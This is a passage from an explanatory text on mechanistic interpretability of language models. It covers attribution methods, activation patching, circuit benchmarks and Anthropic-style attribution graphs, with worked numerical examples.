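The 62% depends on the assumption that the sampler uses Gumbel noise. A program could instead divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as the token's probability, and pick the token whose segment contains a random number. With the segments in the order "sugar", "salt", "soap", 70% of the draws that give "salt" would give "sugar" after the same change. Both samplers have the same output distributions before and after the change, so comparing distributions can't show which percentage is right. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and defend Gumbel noise partly by its long use in research on human choice. Someone with access to the software could check how it samples.

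The method was used on GPT2-XL and Llama-3-8B to see how common model edits change individual texts. Edits aimed at one property, such as gender, also changed unrelated completions. These side effects would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary variation using independent samples. The remaining methods in this section analyze the logits, so they don't involve random sampling.

### Attributing a prediction to input words

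The deletion test shows which words mattered, but it needs one run per word and leaves broken sentences. Using gradients takes less computation, because one backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every word. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to a word's vector measures how quickly the difference would change if the vector moved slightly.

Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, explains why a plain gradient can miss an important word. Imagine an output that rises with an input $x$ until $x = 1$ and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although reducing $x$ to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

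$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

From a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half the line and 0 for the other half. Multiplying its average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. But with a baseline of 1.5, the same input would score 0, so researchers have to justify their choice of baseline. Common baselines for text are vectors of zeros, padding tokens and the average of all word vectors.

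One example in Bau Lab's notes is an agreement error, in which a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". A high score for "cabinets" would suggest that the nearer noun influenced the verb. The lab advises confirming such a result by changing the word. It also warns against reading importance directly from attention weights. Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that these weights often did not correlate with gradient measures, and that very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction.

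### Reading the intermediate layers

The logit lens gives a rough view of what happens between the input words and the output, which attribution to words leaves out. A researcher takes the vector at the final position after some intermediate layer and multiplies it by the matrix that normally comes after the last layer. The result is the output distribution the model would have if it skipped the remaining layers. If the logit difference between "are" and "is" were 0.2 after layer 4, 0.5 after layer 8 and 3 after layer 12, most of the preference for "are" would seem to arise in the last four layers.

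Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, applied the lens to three small models: GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa, which learned to fill in hidden words rather than to continue a text. They used 3,085 sentence beginnings that people had completed. In all three models, the last layer's probabilities best matched the share of people who chose each word. The probabilities of people's answers changed sharply at the very end in GPT-2 and RoBERTa but rose gradually in Pythia. The final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia had a correlation of 0.92, so the two models seem to have reached similar outputs in different ways.

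Part of that contrast may come from the lens. It applies the output matrix to vectors that the model normally processes further, so if a middle layer stores "plural" in a form that only later layers convert, the lens won't show it. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use one matrix both to encode input tokens and to produce logits, whereas Pythia uses a separate matrix for each. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think Pythia's gradual pattern most likely reflects the geometry of its vectors. The lens is also observational, so it can't show that later layers use the information it reveals.

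The logits can also be divided exactly among the parts of the model. Since each layer adds its results to the vector it receives, the final vector is a sum with one term for the input token and one for every attention head and MLP. If $o_c$ is the term from part $c$, and $w_{\text{are}}$ and $w_{\text{is}}$ are the two verbs' entries in the output matrix, then

$$z_{\text{are}} - z_{\text{is}} = \sum_c (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})\cdot o_c.$$

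Most models rescale the final vector before computing the logits, so researchers apply the scale from the actual run to each component's contribution. A logit difference of 3.0 might consist of 0.1 from the input token, 2.2 from one head, −0.6 from another head that favours "is", and 1.3 from the MLPs.

These direct contributions leave out any effect a component has through later components. An early head might copy the grammatical number of "keys" to a later position, where a second head uses it to favour "are". The early head could have a direct contribution of zero even if the model would write "is" without it. Finding such a head requires an intervention.

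### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching uses two prompts, a clean one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that doesn't. For agreement, these can be the two members of a minimal pair:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The keys to the cabinet", and save its activations. Suppose the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" is +3.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, "The key to the cabinet". Suppose the difference is now −1.
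3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one head at one position, with its saved value from the clean run. The later layers compute their results from the altered activation.
4. Measure the logit difference in the patched run. Suppose it is +2.
5. Divide the change by the full gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = \frac{3}{4} = 75\%.$$

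The patch restored 75% of the difference. The odds were 2.7 to 1 for "is" in the corrupted run and 7.4 to 1 for "are" in the patched run, even though the input still contained "key".

Researchers repeat the procedure for every layer and position to follow the information through the model. Just after the first lookup of word vectors, patching the position of "keys" restores 100%, because the two prompts differ only there. After the last layer, patching the final position also restores 100%. The results for the layers in between show where the information about grammatical number moves from one position to the other. The percentages for different parts needn't add up to 100. For example, two heads that carry the same information might each restore 75%.

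### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The procedure also works in reverse. A researcher can run the clean prompt and insert an activation from the corrupted run to see how much of the preference for "are" disappears. The two directions can give completely different results.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain the disagreement by comparing parts of a model to logic gates. Suppose two heads together account for the whole gap between +3 and −1. What a researcher sees after patching just one of them depends on how they combine:

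| How the heads combine | Breaking one in the clean run | Restoring one in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary (AND) | +3 falls to −1 | Stays at −1 |
| Either is enough (OR) | Stays at +3 | −1 rises to +3 |
| Their effects add up (ADDER) | +3 falls to +1 | −1 rises to +1 |

Breaking a part tests whether the behaviour depends on it when everything else is intact. Restoring a part tests whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back when everything else comes from the corrupted prompt. Breaking two heads one at a time will miss both if either is enough for the behaviour (the OR case), and restoring them one at a time will miss both if the behaviour needs the two together (the AND case).

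Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with the task of naming an indirect object. They searched for important connections between parts of the model, both by breaking connections and by restoring them. Connections found only by breaking were candidates for AND gates, those found only by restoring were candidates for OR gates, and those found both ways were candidates for ADDERs. They then removed one or two connections leading into the same part. For the supposed AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For the supposed OR gates, removing one did very little damage, and for the supposed ADDERs, removing two did much more damage than removing one. These results fit the labels, but the labels depend on the two searches producing lists of similar length, so Chen and colleagues kept the lists about equally long. If one list were much longer, it would include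 additive connections missing from the other, and these would be mislabeled.

### Approximating patches with gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every part. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so patching each of them at each position of a 15-token prompt takes 2,160 runs, and there are far more connections between parts than there are parts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass. For an activation $a$, with logit difference $\Delta$,

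$$\text{effect of patching } a \approx (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial a}.$$

If an activation is 2.0 in the clean run and 0.5 in the corrupted run, and the gradient is 0.8, the estimated effect of patching is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.8 = −1.2. Patching should therefore lower the logit difference from +3 to +1.8.

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly between the two runs. It works badly when either of two heads is enough to produce the prediction, because the output barely changes near the clean run and both heads' gradients are close to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient estimates of this type miss these OR connections altogether, while slower search methods find some of them. Averaging gradients at several points between the two runs, as integrated gradients do for input words, reduces the error but takes more computation.

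Adding up the estimates across positions can introduce another error. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, show that most automatic methods give each connection a single score for all positions. If a connection has an effect of +100 at one word and −100 at another, its total is zero and it looks useless. They ranked connections in GPT-2 small with and without this cancellation. Among the top 1% of connections, 17.1% were different, compared with 3.9% when the same method was run on different samples of the data. In a task about completing years, keeping the positions separate produced circuits that matched the model about as well with far fewer connections. To combine results from sentences of different lengths, they label stretches of text by their role, so "war" and "Black Plague" can both be labeled "subject".

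### Agreement and the indirect-object circuit

Subject–verb agreement was one of the first grammatical behaviours researchers studied this way. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) switched the subject between singular and plural and measured the effect of individual neurons in GPT-2 and other models. The models used similar sets of neurons for sentences with similar structures, but two distinct mechanisms for different structures. A model that always gets agreement right may therefore not be applying one rule to all sentences.

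*CausalGym* (2024) used agreement and other grammatical contrasts to compare methods for finding a direction in the activations of Pythia models that controls a given choice, such as singular or plural. The best method was distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping the activations along it changes the output as intended. Marks and colleagues (2025) described agreement in terms of features instead of neurons. In their account, when a clause separates the subject from the verb, some features detect the subject's number, some detect the start of the clause, and others promote singular or plural verb forms. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reuses four of these agreement tasks on the much larger Llama-3.1-8B and attributes its outputs to single neurons and features at individual words.

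The most influential example, from a different task, is Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, which *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes as a landmark among detailed case studies. In Wang and colleagues' account of the sentence about Mary and John, some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others pass this information to the final position, where it steers a third group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

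Later studies have often reused the task, partly because even small models do it well and researchers can choose single-token names, so that clean and corrupted prompts line up position by position. The circuit also set a pattern for explanations, which should state what each group of heads does and support this with interventions. However, the task is unusually tidy, and a method that works on it may not work on messier text.

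### How patching results can mislead

The corrupted prompt determines what a patch can reveal. Replacing "keys" with "key" changes little besides number. Replacing "keys" with a random token, or setting activations to zero, also removes the information that the subject is a noun, so parts that process nouns in general will appear important for agreement. Zeros and random noise can also produce combinations of activations that no real text would. But a corrupted prompt can be too similar to the original. If the logit differences in the two runs were +3.0 and +2.8, a patch that moved the result by 0.1 would count as restoring 50% of the gap between them.

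The measured effect also depends on the choice of measure. If breaking a head reduces the logit difference from +3 to +0.5, the model still gives "are" the higher probability, so accuracy shows no effect. But the odds have fallen from 20 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, and 62.5% of the gap to the corrupted run has gone. Some researchers prefer to compare the whole output distributions before and after using KL divergence, which also registers changes to tokens irrelevant to the task. Others use accuracy to avoid those tokens. Logit differences can detect partial effects too small to change the answer, an advantage that Arora and colleagues credit to a paper by Makelov and others.

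Backup parts can hide the effect of disabling a part of the model. Say one head contributes +2.5 of a logit difference of 3. Disabling it should leave about 0.5, but the result is 2.7, because a second head that had contributed nothing now adds 2.2. The first head still supplied most of the preference in the original run, so the small drop doesn't mean it did nothing. Wang and colleagues found that when they disabled the name movers in the indirect-object circuit, "backup" name movers did much of the copying instead. Philosophers call it preemption when one cause produces an effect that another would have produced in its absence.

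Comparing the expected loss with the observed loss, as in this example, is one way to notice a backup. Breaking several parts at once is more direct, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 40 candidate parts, there are 780 pairs and more than a trillion subsets. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function, so their method of breaking and restoring parts can uncover many of these paths without trying every subset. The method may not distinguish two heads that both work all the time from a pair in which one starts working only after the other is damaged. Direct contributions can help, because a dormant backup contributes nothing to the original logit difference.

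A subtler problem arises when researchers patch a single direction within an activation. Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described this "interpretability illusion" in a 2024 paper that *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) cites. For example, suppose an activation has two components, $(u, v)$. Component $u$ is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. Component $v$ would raise the logit difference by 3 per unit, but it is always 0 on ordinary text. The activation therefore plays no part in agreement.

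Now take the clean value $(1, 0)$ and the corrupted value $(-1, 0)$, and patch only along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$. The two values differ along this direction by $(1, 1)$, so the patched activation is

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second component is now 1, which never happens on ordinary text, and the logit difference rises from −1 to +2. The patch restores 75% of the behaviour, as in the earlier example, even though the model never uses this activation for agreement. Methods such as distributed alignment search look for the direction with the largest intended effect, so they could easily select one like this.

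Patching the whole activation exposes the problem in this case. The result is $(1, 0)$, so the second component stays at 0 and the logit difference stays at −1. We should doubt a direction if patching it has a much larger effect than patching the whole activation that contains it. This check isn't conclusive, because other components of the activation may cancel a direction's real effect.

### Scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

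Methods that find circuits can go wrong in many ways, so researchers need common tests for them. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) provides some, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition based on it. The benchmark's circuit tests cover indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

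Each method ranks the parts or connections of a model, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 50%. It replaces the rest with activations from a matched prompt that has a different answer. If $m$ is the logit difference between the two answers, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a full model $N$ is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. This has the same form as the restoration percentage for a single patch. MIB plots $f$ against circuit size and computes two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, where higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, where 0 is best.

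The CPR and CMD differ in how they score a circuit that leaves out a head opposing the prediction. In the earlier example, the logit difference of 3.0 included −0.6 from a head favouring "is". A circuit without that head would have a difference of 3.6. If $m(\varnothing)$ is −1, its faithfulness is 4.6/4, or 1.15. This improves the CPR, but the extra 0.15 counts as an error in the CMD. The CMD is the better guide for explaining what the model did, because the opposing head was part of the calculation. Arad and colleagues also recommend it for describing a model's full algorithm, including when the behaviour is undesirable.

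These are some of the competition's results on hidden test data. "Matched" and "average" describe the activations that a method used as replacements while searching for the circuit:

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2: CMD | Indirect objects, GPT-2: CPR | Multiple choice, Qwen: CMD | Multiple choice, Qwen: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | – | 0.73 | – |
| Gradient estimate, average | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
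| Gradient estimate, matched | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs, matched | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Combination of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.04 | 1.19 |
| Filtering out connections with unstable effects | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.08 | 1.04 |

The best circuits for indirect objects come very close to the full model's preference. Switching from average to matched activations helps a lot, though some of the gain may come from using the same type of replacement as the benchmark. Circuits match the model less closely on harder tasks. On the more difficult science questions in Llama, the CMD was 0.18 for the simple gradient estimate and 0.22 for integrated gradients on inputs. Refinements do not always help. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, the filtering method had a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the simple estimate.

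The two columns for a task can't describe the same circuits. A CPR of 1.85 means that the area under the curve exceeds the ideal by 0.85, so the same circuits would have a CMD of at least 0.85, but the reported CMD is 0.03. The methods must have selected different connections for the two measures, so the two scores together aren't evidence for a single circuit.

CPR scores have since risen considerably. Arora and colleagues report that their method, Matryoshka Attribution, leads the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. The method learns an importance score for every part or connection. At each training step it picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring parts, replaces the others with activations from the matched prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. A single ranking gives circuits of every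 size, each containing the smaller ones.

A circuit that matched the model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so 5.6 means that these circuits favour the correct answers much more strongly than the full models do. That is an impressive result for finding parts that promote an answer, but the circuits don't closely match the models' preferences. Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in the measure. Logit differences have no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some sizes can make up for poor faithfulness at others. Also, half of the area comes from circuits with between 50% and 100% of the parts, where even a random ranking scores about 0.25 as the circuit grows to include the whole model.

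They also propose a score called compactness, which counts how often a circuit prefers the correct answer and gives small circuits much more weight. Matryoshka Attribution also does well on compactness, but its lead is much smaller than on CPR, and integrated gradients sometimes matches or slightly beats it. Compactness ignores how strongly a circuit prefers the correct answer, so it doesn't penalize a circuit that reduces the odds from 20:1 to 1.6:1.

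None of these scores shows whether a different circuit would do equally well. They are also averages over a task, so they can hide errors that cancel out across prompts, as average effects can in behavioural studies. To explain why the model wrote "are" after one particular sentence, a researcher has to test the circuit on that sentence.

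## Tracing the steps inside a model with attribution graphs

Activation patching can show that an attention head mattered to a prediction, but a researcher must still work out what the head contributed. Patching also requires a second prompt, so the researcher must choose a contrast in advance. An attribution graph starts from a single prompt and output. It divides the model's calculation into units that people can often name, and estimates how strongly each unit influenced the others.

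The usual procedure comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

### Replacing neurons with features

The neurons in a model's MLPs are hard to use in an explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers commonly attribute this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using many more units, with only a few active at once. These units are the features in the graph.

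Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and decoder vectors, which determine what it adds to the calculation. The transcoder takes the dot product of the encoder vector with the model's activation vector at one layer. If the dot product is below a threshold, the feature's activation is zero; otherwise the activation equals the dot product. With a threshold of 1, a dot product of 0.7 gives an activation of 0, and a dot product of 1.4 gives an activation of 1.4.

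A sparse autoencoder, an older tool for finding features, reconstructs the same activations it receives. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can take the MLP's place. In a *cross-layer* transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'},$$

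where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$, and the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}$ contains their decoder vectors for layer $\ell$. Training reduces the squared difference between these predictions and the real MLP outputs, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Training a transcoder takes a lot of computation. For Google's Gemma 2, it takes an estimated 210 hours on one H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter version and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

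Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement's most probable next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easy ones.

Letting features write to many layers makes graphs shorter, but it can also hide steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features that activated one another. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at layer 1. The per-layer graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features that alternately reinforced each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show. If the original model does use these steps, the shorter graph misdescribes it.

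### Matching the original model on one prompt

The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, so it is a poor basis for explaining a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model for the prompt under study. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the scales it uses to normalise vectors, and keep these fixed. At every layer and position, they also add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. Each difference becomes an error node in the graph.

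The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but this isn't evidence that the features are right. The error nodes supply everything the features miss, so the outputs would match even with a useless transcoder. To judge the features, we need to know how much of the calculation depends on the error nodes.

Fixing the attention patterns and scales also makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

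$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation. The number $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, whether direct or through attention heads. If the source has an activation of 2 and $w$ is 0.4, the edge is 0.8. Suppose the target also receives 0.5 from a word in the prompt and −0.3 from an error node. The three edges add up to 1.0, which is the number that the target's threshold applies to. One backward pass per target gives all of its incoming edges.

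Besides feature and error nodes, the graph has nodes for the prompt tokens and the most probable output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one.

### Adding up influence over all paths

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, and many features affect the output only through other features. To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they total 1. They put the results in a matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. $A$ then contains the influence of paths with one step, $A^2$ of paths with two steps, and so on. The total is

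$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends because edges only run forward through the model.

Consider a graph with one input, one feature and one output. The output takes 0.3 of its influence directly from the input, 0.5 from the feature and 0.2 from an error node. The feature takes 0.8 from the input and 0.2 from another error node. With both error nodes in one column, and the order input, error, feature, output, the matrices are

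$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0.8&0.2&0&0\\ 0.3&0.2&0.5&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0.8&0.2&0&0\\ 0.7&0.3&0.5&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input influences the output directly with weight 0.3 and through the feature with weight 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. So 0.7 of the influence on the output comes from the input, and the other 0.3 comes from error nodes.

The share that goes back to the input is the graph's replacement score, here 0.7. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's immediate inputs that comes from something other than errors, with more weight on influential nodes. In the example, that share is 0.8 for both the feature and the output, so the completeness score is 0.8. The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path.

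The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph for this prompt had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. These scores come from single graphs that the paper offers as illustrations, so they don't measure the method's average performance.

A replacement score of 0.7 does not mean that the features account for 70% of a logit, because the calculation uses absolute values. If a feature receives +5 from one source and −5 from another, the two inputs count as equally influential even though they cancel out.

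The next step is to prune the graph. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. A graph small enough to read leaves out a noticeable part of the calculation. For a prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes with a completeness score of 0.70, a looser setting left 236 nodes with a score of 0.87, and a stricter one left 27 nodes with a score of 0.58.

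### Labelling, grouping and intervening

To label a feature, a researcher reads texts on which it is strongly active and looks at the output tokens it promotes. Features that respond to a particular word or promote one are the easiest to label. Features in the middle layers are usually harder to label, and labels can be wrong even for simple arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5.

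The researcher then groups features that have the same role on this prompt. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts, but only its first letter mattered here, so the researchers merged them into one "supernode".

Features can also be much narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. To explain why the model chose "during", a researcher has to group several features by hand, and may need a different group for each prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

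Since the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in the original and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. They compute altered MLP outputs for a range of layers, hold the outputs at those values, and run the later layers with attention patterns still fixed.

Part of the agreement is guaranteed, because if the graph has an edge from feature X to feature Y, suppressing X within that range of layers reduces Y by the same linear calculation that produced the edge. A real test is whether the change in Y then affects a third feature, or the output, as predicted. The researchers also had some freedom in how they ran the tests. They usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect, and they often had to set features to negative values because setting them to zero changed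 too little. They suspect each intervention captures only part of the mechanism.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a model that had memorised the state capital for every large city would also answer "Sacramento".

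*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used an attribution graph to find the intermediate steps. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Features for the word "capital" activate a group, labelled "say a capital", that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both promote "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin".

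They then suppressed each group in the original model:

- Without the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features became less active, but the "say a capital" features hardly changed. The model wrote the capitals of other states.
- Without the "capital" features, the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features became less active, but the "Texas" features hardly changed.
- Without the "say a capital" features, the model wrote words that are not capitals.

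The most informative test replaced the intermediate step. The researchers made a second graph for the prompt about Oakland and found "California" features where the Dallas graph had "Texas" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because such a link wouldn't depend on the state.

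The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so there is a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The swap doesn't measure how much each route contributed to the original answer, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate "California". Other swaps also worked, but some needed stronger activation when the new features did not represent a US state.

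### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Asked to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

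When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Suppressing both groups and activating a "green" feature changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. The "rabbit" features also appeared in the graph for the word "like", so they influenced the words leading up to the end of the line.

According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Hanna and Ameisen based a later study of rhymes on two conditions for this kind of planning: a feature must predict the word before the model writes it, and it must causally affect that word. The "rabbit" features meet both. In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" and "green", and the line ended in the intended word 70% of the time. One line they list as a success ends in "hare", so they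 may have counted close matches. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some words.

### How well graphs predict the original model

The researchers selected these two cases from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and add that even in those cases the graphs explained only a small part of what the model did. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, but the estimate gives readers some idea of how many graphs were unsuccessful.

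Ameisen and colleagues also ran a more systematic check on 20 prompts, switching off each feature in the graph in turn and measuring how much the activations of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so this result shows that features with more influence in the graph tended to have larger effects, but not that the graph predicted the size of an effect. It doesn't show that the graph predicted the direction either, because the researchers used absolute values. Some of the agreement comes from the direct effects that the method guarantees.

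Another check was to make the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compare how the activations in later layers responded. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For some layers and types of change, it was closer to 0.6. Over the following layers, the direction of the replacement model's response gradually became less accurate. Its size could become very inaccurate, perhaps because the local replacement model keeps the normalisation fixed.

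So a graph predicts a feature's effects fairly well over the next few layers, but much less well many layers later. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their case studies worked better than these measurements suggest partly because they used coarse tests, changing whole groups of features and checking whether the results went in the expected direction. For the Dallas prompt, the strongest evidence is the change in the original model's answer, the kind of result Lindsey and colleagues consider most important.

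### Where attribution graphs fail

Some failures follow directly from how the method works. For example, when a multiple-choice question asks what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer mainly to the letter B and to a feature active on the text after it, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Attention heads selected the right option, and the method treats their attention patterns as given, so it can trace what information moved between positions but not why a head moved it from one position rather than another.

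In another example, a user requests malware, writing in scrambled text with random capitals, and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to the request. The transcoder probably reconstructs such text badly because it is so unlike ordinary prompts. Low scores can be a sign of this problem, but leaving attention unexplained doesn't lower the replacement score. The graph for the multiple-choice question could therefore score well and still leave out the important step.

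Graphs also omit inactive features, even if their inactivity explains the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question. Features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress them. The model may invent an answer because something suppressed the "can't answer" features, but a graph of active features won't include them. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the fictional "Michael Batkin", so they again needed a second prompt and an idea of what to compare.

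### Open tools and graphs that explain attention

At first, researchers outside Anthropic had no public code for the whole procedure. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that computes, prunes and displays graphs and runs interventions. It works on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and people can use it through the website Neuronpedia to make graphs without writing code. One example graph explains Gemma 2 2B's prediction after "The keys on the cabinet" and includes a feature that seems to respond to the ends of plural subjects.

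By default, circuit-tracer explains the ten most probable next tokens, or fewer if they cover 95% of the probability. It can also explain the difference between two logits, which is better for finding out why the model preferred "are" to "is". The library needs transcoders that have already been trained. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers another library for cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) applies the approach to text in several languages, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that process images.

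Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the missing explanations of attention. Before softmax, the score with which a head attends from one position to another is a product of two activation vectors,

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k,$$

where $x_q$ comes from the position that attends, $x_k$ from the position that it attends to, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Writing both vectors as sums of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and errors. Two features at each position give four pairs, and 200 at each give 40,000, so researchers look at the largest terms first. For each edge in the graph, they also calculate how much of it passed through each head.

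For the question about World War II, the researchers found attention heads that generally tend to attend to text where "correct answer" features are active. The heads did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. To test this explanation, the researchers suppressed these features on option B and added them to A or C, and they report that the results supported it.

The same method explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a passage about visiting "Aunt Sally" that ends with the word "Aunt". The original graph could only trace "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally". The new analysis found heads that attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match, the model predicted typical aunt names instead. They had to do this in 3–10% of all heads, but fewer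 than half as many were enough when the other heads' attention patterns were fixed. This is probably because other heads had been compensating, like the backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit.

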